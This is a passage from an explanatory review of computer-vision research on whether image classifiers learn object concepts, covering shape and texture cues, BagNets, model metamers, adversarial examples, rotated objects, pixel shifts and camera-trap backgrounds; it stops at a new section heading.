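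Heinert and colleagues found a better predictor of accuracy on the distorted pictures. They made one version of each picture with the texture smoothed away and another with irregular pieces jumbled together, then averaged a model's accuracy on the two versions relative to its accuracy on the originals. This average had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the distorted pictures. A model scores well if it can use either shape or texture when the other is missing, whichever it prefers. The high correlation is not very surprising, since both numbers measure how well a model copes with damaged pictures, but it suggests that having several usable cues matters more than favouring shape, as humans do. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper as finding that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation more widely.

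Whether a preference for shape helps also depends on the task. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compares a standard convolutional network with one whose pattern detectors cover a wider area, which makes it more sensitive to overall shape. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on several small collections of pictures. The shape-biased network was more accurate on sketches, at 57.6% against 54.5%, and slightly more accurate on silhouettes and traffic signs. On photographs of dog breeds, it reached only 45.0%, against 71.5% for the standard network. Many breeds have similar outlines and differ in their coats, so a classifier that relies less on texture loses much of the information that distinguishes them.

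## Images that networks treat as the same and people do not

In tests with elephant skin and shuffled squares, researchers choose a cue in advance. They can also start from the network and search for different images that produce the same output. Every classifier has such images, because it reduces a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, to 1,000 probabilities or fewer. Every classifier is therefore invariant to some changes, but an object concept requires invariance to particular ones. For example, the output should stay the same when a cat turns its head but change when the cat's parts no longer form a cat.

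### Classifying a picture by its patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. The network, called a BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which most of the pattern detectors that cover 3 × 3 positions are replaced with detectors that cover only one. In an ordinary ResNet-50, stacking the wider detectors lets the later layers combine information from the whole picture. In a BagNet, each unit in the last stage of pattern detection receives information from only one small patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The BagNet scores each patch for every label, averages each label's scores over all the patches, and applies the softmax to the averages.

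Suppose a picture has only three patches and the network has only two labels:

| Patch | Score for "bicycle" | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 5 | 3 |
| Handlebar | 3 | −1 |
| Road | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The softmax turns these averages into a probability of 0.73 for "bicycle". Moving the wheel above the handlebar leaves the same three scores in the average, so the probability is still 0.73. A picture of three loose wheels has averages of 5 and 3, which give "bicycle" a probability of 0.88. Brendel and Bethge give a similar example of five unconnected wheels, which would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

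Before deep learning, the most successful classifiers also counted local patterns and ignored their positions. Their top-five accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which one of their top five answers was right, reached up to 75%. The table gives top-five accuracy for BagNets from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested each network on the same image collection it was trained on.

| Largest region the network can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
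|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole picture (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, comes within 6.5 percentage points of ResNet-50's accuracy. (Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher accuracies, 80.5% for 17-pixel patches and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches.) On the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet, the gap grows to 30 points.

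Each patch has its own scores, so one can look up which patches count most towards a label. For the tench, a large fish, these patches show fingers against a greenish background, because people usually hold the fish up for the photograph. For book jackets they show lettering, which leads to confusion with T-shirts and websites. The BagNet labelled one picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of cucumber in it had green edges like an apple's. VGG-16, an ordinary network, also got that picture wrong.

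The accuracy figures show that a classifier can do most of the ImageNet task without any information about global shape. An ordinary network such as ResNet-50 could also use the arrangement of features, so Brendel and Bethge ran several tests of whether ordinary networks classify images without it.

In one test, researchers scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis program, which keeps the local patterns but moves them around. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original pictures and 79.4% on the scrambled ones, many of which people found very hard to recognise. The test favours a network over a person, because the program builds each scrambled picture by matching averaged responses inside a network. The program also doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, and researchers had not fully worked out why.

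Another test covered squares of the picture, separately and then together. In a BagNet, the effects add up as long as the squares are far enough apart. For example, if covering either wheel lowers the bicycle score by 2, covering both lowers it by 4. If a network's score also depends on how the wheels relate to each other, covering both could lower it by a different amount. VGG-16 behaved almost like a BagNet for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but in deeper and more accurate networks the effects added up less closely.

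Brendel and Bethge also used a BagNet to find the 100 most informative squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, and covered them. The average probability of the network's leading label fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in the much deeper ResNet-152. Covering the squares that other methods picked did less damage, even though those methods had access to the tested network's weights. So ordinary networks depend on many of the same patches as BagNets. But the test does not show that they ignore how the patches are arranged, because covering a dog's face would also hurt a classifier that used both the face and its position on the body.

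On this evidence, VGG-16 is close to a bag of patches, and the deeper networks only partly resemble one. The shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues can't show how closely ResNet-50 resembles one, because dividing an image into 37-pixel squares splits nearly every 33-pixel patch.

### Model metamers

BagNets have an invariance by design. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, investigated which invariances ordinary networks learn. They generated model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network. The term comes from research on perception, where metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour.

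To make one, the researchers feed a photograph of, say, a cat into the network and record all the activations at the chosen stage, A. They then feed in an image of random noise, record its activations, A′, and compute the mismatch:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The weights stay fixed, and backpropagation computes how to change each pixel of the noise to reduce the mismatch. After 24,000 small steps, A′ is very close to A. Later stages receive their input from the matched stage, so their activations match too, and the network gives the image the same label as the photograph. Feather and colleagues discarded any metamer that the network labeled differently, or whose activations matched the photograph's no better than those of two random pictures might match each other.

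They made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 in each of the 16 categories from the cat-and-elephant experiment, and tested people online with nearly the same procedure. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In a laboratory pilot, people named ordinary photographs correctly 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well.

People recognised metamers from the early stages of a network, which look much like the original photograph. Recognition fell with each stage and was close to guessing at the last ones. This was true of five networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection and five trained on larger collections. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs.

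An object concept has to be selective as well as invariant, and these networks fail badly on selectivity. An image in which nobody can see a cat can produce the same activations as a photograph of a cat. Such images, called metamers, are evidence against the claim that the late layers represent what people mean by "cat". They may not predict a network's errors, because they would never occur on a street and training on photographs doesn't teach a network to separate cats from noise. Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it classified unusual images such as silhouettes and line drawings.

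Feather and colleagues then changed how the networks trained:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on Stylized-ImageNet | No improvement |
| Training without labels, so that different crops of one picture get similar representations | Some improvement at middle stages; still near guessing at the end |
| Random small changes to the training pictures | Much less benefit than from adversarial training |
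| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late-stage metamers remain harder to recognise than photographs |

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training picture that most pushes the network away from the right label, then trains the network on the changed picture with the right label. Stylised training fails even though it greatly raises shape bias, which shows that a network can classify by shape rather than texture in the conflict test while its late layers still respond to noise as they do to a cat.

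Many networks reduce the resolution of their internal maps without first filtering out the finest detail, which distorts the signal. Adding this filter also made metamers from the middle stages much more recognisable, but it had little effect at the final stages.

The researchers also tested each network's metamers on other networks. Most other networks failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Many of the ResNet-50's invariances therefore appear to be peculiar to it, since networks trained for the same task should share the invariances that object recognition requires. People also tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised well.

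Each person may also have invariances that other people do not share. Nobody can check this directly, because computing a metamer requires full access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such invariances, since changes in training and design made them weaker in networks.

Human vision may not discard pose and lighting at all. A person who recognises a cat can usually also tell which way it is facing. The brain might keep identity and pose as separate directions in one representation, so that it can read off the identity whatever the pose. If so, an object concept does not require invariance in the strict sense, where all views of an object share one representation. A classifier would only need to give the same answer for every view of the object.

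### Changing the object without changing the answer

The metamers started as noise, and most still looked like noise at the end. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made images that look like a different object to people but that the network still gives the original label.

The researchers used an invertible network, in which every layer can run backwards, so the picture can be reconstructed exactly from the final numbers. With ImageNet's labels, 1,000 of those numbers are the label scores. The classifier ignores the rest, which would be about 149,500 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities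 as the first for all 1,000 labels.

The invertible network was a reasonably good classifier. Its top answer was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 30.4% for an 18-layer ResNet and 24.7% for a 50-layer one. A standard 152-layer ResNet, which is not invertible, failed in the same way when Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one picture step by step to match the scores of another.

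Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance. The ignored numbers held enough information for a person to identify the object in the picture, but the label scores did not depend on it. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does little to train a network to use more evidence than it needs.

The researchers ran a cleaner test with handwritten digits. They added one pixel to the left side of each training picture, at a position that revealed the digit. The invertible network made no errors on the training pictures. When the researchers removed the pixel, leaving the digit as clear as before, the network's error rate rose to 57%, and a ResNet's rose to 74%. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one in the test. The error rate was then 74% for the invertible network and 88% for the ResNet, compared with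 90% for random guessing.

To counter this, they trained a second classifier to guess the digit from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. The main network then had to move all the information about the digit into its label scores. The invertible network's error fell from 57% to 35% without the pixel, and from 74% to 60% with random backgrounds, which is still very high for digits that anyone can read. Changing the loss can therefore fix part of the problem, at least with small pictures of digits.

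Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their answer when a change altered the true label. For example, a short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and a network trained to ignore all changes below a certain size may also ignore that stroke. This result is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, because the two tests use different images. Feather and colleagues start the matching process from noise and examine the image it produces, while Jacobsen searches close to a real picture for the changes that matter most.

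### Patterns that people do not see

Networks also make the reverse error, changing their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered to cause this error is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations work because they change patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flaws, caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents of a limited training set.

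Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most harmful change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

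E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small changes to the pixels can make it point to the wrong label. Suppose that photographs of cats contained a fixed pattern that made some pixels one brightness level out of 255 lighter and others one level darker, and that photographs of dogs contained the reverse pattern. A network could detect the pattern by adding up its effect across thousands of pixels, but a person wouldn't notice it. An adversary could replace the cat pattern with the dog pattern by changing each pixel by two levels, and the photograph would still look like a cat to a person.

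To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture very slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the altered set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. A new network trained on this set scored 63.3% on unaltered pictures with correct labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained the same way scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

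In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "ship". The visible animal then predicted the training label perfectly but would give the wrong answer in the test. A network that had learned only from the visible animal would score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it had picked up the invisible patterns even though the visible ones would have worked just as well in training.

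A small part of the 63.3% may come from visible information about the new category, because Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that the alterations can carry over a little of it. This can't explain the result in the harder version, where the visible content mostly points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Predictive patterns therefore explain only some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are in general, and argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

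Even with these limits, the experiment is strong evidence that classifiers learn appearance statistics. The patterns correlate with the labels in new pictures as well as in the training set, so they are real regularities in the dataset, but they have nothing to do with what people mean by a cat.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks learning similar fragile features from similar pictures. Metamers made for one network, however, mostly fail with others. The training pictures may therefore largely determine which patterns a network responds to, and the details of its design and training may determine much of what it ignores. If so, two classifiers with the same accuracy could fail on quite different unfamiliar images.

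### Do newer networks use the arrangement of parts?

Most of the networks in these experiments date from before 2020. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests newer ones on arrangement, using images made of 16 square pieces. For example, the same pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A classifier that only counts what is in the pieces must give both images the same label.

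The researchers make the puzzles with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. At each step, the generator computes a correction that would make the picture more like a wolf. The researchers then rearrange the pieces, and the generator computes a second correction that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. They combine the two corrections. Because the generator works on both arrangements at once, the pieces fit together fairly naturally in both, unlike the squares of a shuffled photograph.

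A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would get about one pair in 81 right, or 1.2%. Shape bias can rise simply because a network gets worse at using texture, but ignoring texture improves this score only if the network can also recognise both arrangements.

The researchers tested 86 trained networks. The table shows some of the results, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy counting only the first answer.

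| Network | Both objects named | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | 76.1% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2, a transformer trained on pictures without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The best networks came close to the human score. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement. SigLIP trained on captions instead of category labels and on far more pictures, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

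The scores also distinguish a network's use of arrangement from its shape bias. Stylised training and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score, which fits the suspicion that these methods mainly teach a network to rely less on texture. Across all the networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64.

A network might still solve the puzzles using only the joins, where neighbouring pieces create new local patterns. The BagNets are a good test of this, because their patches can straddle a join but can't cover the whole object. Their scores of 1.4% to 5.5% suggest that the joins alone provide very little useful information.

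The researchers also looked at how DINOv2 solves the puzzles. Transformers use attention to pass information between patches of the picture. When the researchers restricted each patch in a middle layer to information from patches at most two steps away, the score dropped sharply. When they allowed only information from more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The transformer trained on labels, which had a much lower score, depended less on distant patches.

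Another analysis compared the internal representations of pictures that shared either their pieces or their category. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another caption-trained network, which scored 77.8%, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had similar representations. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer mattered, and two wolves made of different pieces were more alike. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained more alike in every layer. So at least some newer networks form representations that depend on the whole object, as an object concept would require, while ResNet-50 remains much closer to a bag of parts.

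This is the best evidence so far for the first answer, but the test is narrow. The scores in the table are consistent with a test of only 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories, so small differences between networks mean little. Networks with high scores also relied more on the object than on the background in another test, with a correlation of 0.76, but they differ from the others in training data and method too. The puzzles show each object clearly, in black on a grey background, so a network could solve them all and still fail to recognise the same animals lying on their backs or standing in unexpected places.

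## Familiar objects in unusual poses and places

Turning an object over moves or hides most of the local patterns in its image, and putting it in a new place changes everything around it. Neither changes its label. A driving system can encounter both, such as a lorry on its side or a cow on a motorway. Researchers have tested classifiers on both kinds of change, and also on single-pixel shifts, which affect predictions more than the design of the networks would suggest.

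### Turning objects over

Computer graphics can show an object from any side, which few collections of photographs do. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects on a plain background. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on these images. It labelled 83% of the images correctly when the viewpoints were familiar, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs. When the poses were random, it labelled only 3.09% correctly for the median object.

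The 3% overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's position and distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. But turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees about a single axis could make the network mislabel it, even when the network had labelled it correctly in the starting pose.

Nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong also fooled AlexNet (99.9%) and ResNet-50 (99.4%). Most of this overlap could come from the high failure rate alone. If every network fails on about 97% of random poses, then about 97% of one network's errors will also fool another, even if their weaknesses are unrelated.

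Alcorn and colleagues also added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training pictures, but networks trained this way still did poorly on other objects from the same classes. This is what we would expect if a network trained on an overturned bus learned how that particular bus looks from below, rather than how turning over changes the appearance of any bus. However, the training used only one 3D model per class, which gave the networks little chance to learn anything more general.

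Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation better. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and tested 38 newer networks. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with upright views, and by 45.5 points in the worst network. The smallest fall was 14.5 points, for a version of EfficientNet (a convolutional network) trained on about 300 million pictures. All the networks did worst when the object was rotated by 90 degrees, an angle at which even the best one classified a tank as a shield.

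The training data for this EfficientNet included rotated copies of the pictures. The model performed very well when the researchers rotated the whole picture, including the background, but less well when they turned the object in depth, which brings new surfaces into view.

Accuracy fell further when changes were combined. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and the best network scored 75%. For most of the networks, they could predict accuracy on the combined changes by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time with unusual sizes and 70% with unusual rotations should be right about 56% of the time with both. A rare object on a road is often unusual in several ways at once, so tests that change one thing at a time may overestimate accuracy.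 ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, varies rotation, viewpoint and background together for this reason, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused an error.

Accuracy fell much less on photographs of real objects. Abbas and Deny used videos that people filmed while walking around common objects, and accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Someone walking around a chair seldom sees it from below, so the serious failures probably occur only with more unusual views.

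### People and networks on the same rotated objects

Neither study tested people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and AI models the same task. They rendered 51 objects on a plain background, each upright and in 180 random rotations, and ran all the images through the EfficientNet that did best in the earlier study. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet labelled correctly, and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

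Each image came with two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. One label was correct, and the other was EfficientNet's wrong answer or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second choice. The 24 human observers saw the images for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise, and later saw them again with no time limit. The researchers also tested five networks trained only on images, comparing each network's scores for the two labels and ignoring the other 998. The vision-language models received the image with a written question, except for SigLIP, which scored how well each label matched the image.

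| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
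| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The networks scored nearly perfectly on upright objects, so they could handle computer-generated images. Rotation caused the drop in scores, and there was no background that could have affected them.

The choice of images makes the drop look larger than it would be for random poses. EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated images, and for these the alternative label was EfficientNet's own mistake. Networks tend to make similar mistakes, so these labels put the five vision networks at a disadvantage against people. The networks averaged 54.2% on those 45 images, barely better than guessing. The other 51 images favour the networks, if anything, because EfficientNet had labelled them correctly. The five networks averaged 80.0% on these, while people were nearly perfect.

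The result for a random sample of poses would fall between the two averages. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the averages by that rate gives about 76%, so the gap between these networks and people would be roughly 23 points instead of 32. This crude estimate suggests that the selection exaggerated the gap without creating it.

People recognized rotated objects better when they had more time. After 40 milliseconds they did about as well as the vision networks, and after 150 they did much better. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average and made almost no mistakes. Studies of the brain suggest that visual signals travel mainly in one direction for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and that later areas then start sending signals back to earlier ones. This feedback may let people recognize rotated objects. People may also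 just need more time to gather enough information, or to move their eyes from one part of the object to another.

If the feedback explanation is right, human invariance to rotation comes partly from extra processing of difficult images. That would be a problem for the simplest version of the first answer, in which an object concept is a unit or pattern that responds to the object in any pose at the end of a single pass. People clearly have object concepts, yet their recognition was also fragile after 40 milliseconds.

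Similar scores at 40 milliseconds did not come from similar mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. The networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people chose correctly. A jellyfish was hard for people, probably because its outline resembles a lampshade, but easy for the networks, which could use the pattern on its body. These examples fit earlier evidence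 that ordinary classifiers depend on local detail, though a handful of pictures is too few to establish it.

### What Gemini's score changes

Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people with unlimited time, so at least some neural networks can recognise familiar objects in unusual poses. It is less clear why Gemini succeeded where the others failed.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model can use both labels while it processes the image, somewhat as a person might look again at a strange object after reading the word "stretcher". This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus received the labels in the same way and scored below 50%, while SigLIP, which only matches pictures to text, beat all five vision networks. Gemini may have trained on more images, or on more images of rotated objects, but its developer has published too little to check. The 3D models were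 also available online, so although the rendered images were new, Gemini may have trained on other views of the same objects.

The other vision-language models struggled like the vision networks to varying degrees, so performance in 2024 depended heavily on the model. Later tests of related skills suggest that recognising a rotated object and understanding the rotation are separate abilities. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. On average, the models did slightly better than healthy adults at high-level recognition, which included identifying objects from various views. But each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 16 to 18 tests, and basic judgements, such as comparing the lengths or orientations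 of lines, were among its weakest areas.

The same split appears in *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026). Nine open-source vision-language models could tell whether an object had rotated between two images 84.2% of the time. When they had to judge roughly how far it had turned, they scored 39.2%, while guessing would score 33.3% and people scored 88.9%. Commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) used abstract geometric figures and found that a Gemini model did almost as well as people after a rotation of 90 degrees but worse at other angles. The angle hardly affected people's performance.

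A model can plausibly name an upturned guitar without any general way of working out what a rotation does, either because the strings and sound hole are recognisable from many angles or because it has trained on many views of guitars. A geometric figure has no such distinctive parts. Relying on distinctive parts or many training views would be enough for most familiar objects, but it would help less with an object the model has seen from only one side.

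Some evidence suggests that networks represent more about rotation than their answers show. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested whether the internal representations of vision transformers could separate a rotated object from its mirror image. Representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 did this better than those from transformers trained on labels, and middle layers did better than final ones. Larger rotations were harder for the models, and they also take people longer. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports a similar decline when models mark out an object in a picture after seeing it from other viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but for coat racks and guitar stands it became one of the worst when the viewpoint changed the most. Newer training has therefore reduced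 the dependence on viewpoint but has not removed it.

### Moving the picture by one pixel

Convolutional networks are more sensitive to position than expected, given that they apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image and train on shifted copies of the pictures. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 ImageNet test photographs by one pixel and checked whether the network's top label changed. With photographs cropped in the usual way, two trained copies of ResNet-50 changed their label 6% and 14% of the time. With photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels across and placed in a black frame, the figures were 20% and 29%. Every photograph in a test moved by the same small amount, and nobody searched for shifts that would change the label, as one does to make an adversarial example.

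The cause is downsampling, in which the network saves computation by keeping only some of the positions in a layer, often every second one. Suppose a wheel detector covers seven positions and outputs 1 at the wheel's position and 0 at the other six, and the network adds up these outputs. Without downsampling, the total is 1 wherever the wheel is. If the network keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the total is still 1 for a wheel at position 3 but 0 for a wheel at position 4.

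Engineers have long known that they can remedy this by blurring the responses before discarding any, so that neighbouring positions also carry some of the signal. The table, based on Azulay and Weiss's example, shows what happens next in a network.

| Step | Wheel at position 4 | Total | Wheel at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
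| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| After keeping every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After setting values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Blurring keeps the totals equal until the last step, the network's non-linear function, which makes the result depend on position again. In the experiments, networks with added blur still changed their label about 15% of the time when the photographs were an unfamiliar size. A small network with no downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but it requires too much computation for large pictures.

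During training, a network still learns to ignore shifts to some extent. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test photograph was by comparing it with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using a network's internal representation. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a typical photograph, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Almost every photograph of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is a centred close-up of the dog's face, so a network can label all of those correctly without learning to recognise a terrier in the distance.

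This finding is more relevant to the dispute than the flaw in downsampling, which engineers might fix without teaching a network anything about objects. The networks had learned to ignore shifts only in the kinds of picture they trained on. An unusual-looking object is therefore harder to classify both because the network has fewer examples of it and because the network is less stable when the object moves slightly.

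Some researchers expected much larger training sets to solve the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this with DINOv2 and with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures. They shifted each picture as if the camera had turned slightly, so that one column of pixels left on one side and a new column entered on the other. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. The table shows how often the output changed for a random shift and for the most harmful shift within the limit.

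| What changed | ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift of one pixel | 5.5% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Label, worst shift of one pixel | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| Label, worst shift of up to nine pixels | 30.2% | 34.8% | 15.8% |
| Most similar picture, worst shift of one pixel | 53.7% | 43.0% | 37.6% |

The last row is behind the paper's headline figure of about 40%, and it needs some care. The researchers took 1,300 other pictures from the same class and checked which was closest to the test picture in the network's representation. If two of the 1,300 are almost equally close, a tiny change can swap their order without affecting the label. The label itself is a better guide to recognition, and by that measure DINOv2 was about twice as stable as ResNet-50, while OpenCLIP was no better than ResNet-50 despite its huge training set. (OpenCLIP was also the less accurate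 of the two newer models in this test, so more of its decisions were probably close calls.)

Shifman and Weiss nearly eliminated the problem without retraining the network. Their program uses a fixed rule to choose a smaller region of the picture and gives only that region to the network. The original and shifted pictures usually lead to the same region, so the network receives identical input. With this rule, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 1.3% of the pictures, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The system became almost invariant to small shifts although the network itself was unchanged, so a system's invariance is not always evidence of what its network has learned.

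### Animals in front of a new camera

Ecologists use camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes. The background is nearly the same in every picture from one site, and each site has its own mix of species. If coyotes are common at one site, a classifier can learn to associate the rocks there with coyotes. It will then seem to recognize coyotes when tested on new pictures from that site.

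Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on different days and at nine new sites in the region. The animals belonged to the same 15 classes, in similar overall proportions.

| | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
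| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the error rate at both familiar and new sites. But the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the surrounding scenery isn't the only thing that transfers badly. A new site can also have different lighting, a different type of camera and a different angle on the animals, and a cropped picture still has some vegetation around the animal's outline. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers rely on local conditions, but it can't separate the effect of the background from the effects of the other conditions.

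Moving a classifier to another part of the world is harder still. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the backgrounds change and because the classifier has no label for some of the species there. It proposes using a general detector to find any animal, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. This split is sensible because finding an animal requires less local knowledge than naming it. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, alongside a collection from the Serengeti, to test how a change of region affects models.

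Beery and colleagues also give the example of cows on a beach. A commercial labelling service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, the service's top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", which were all correct but did not include an animal.

### Backgrounds that fit less and less

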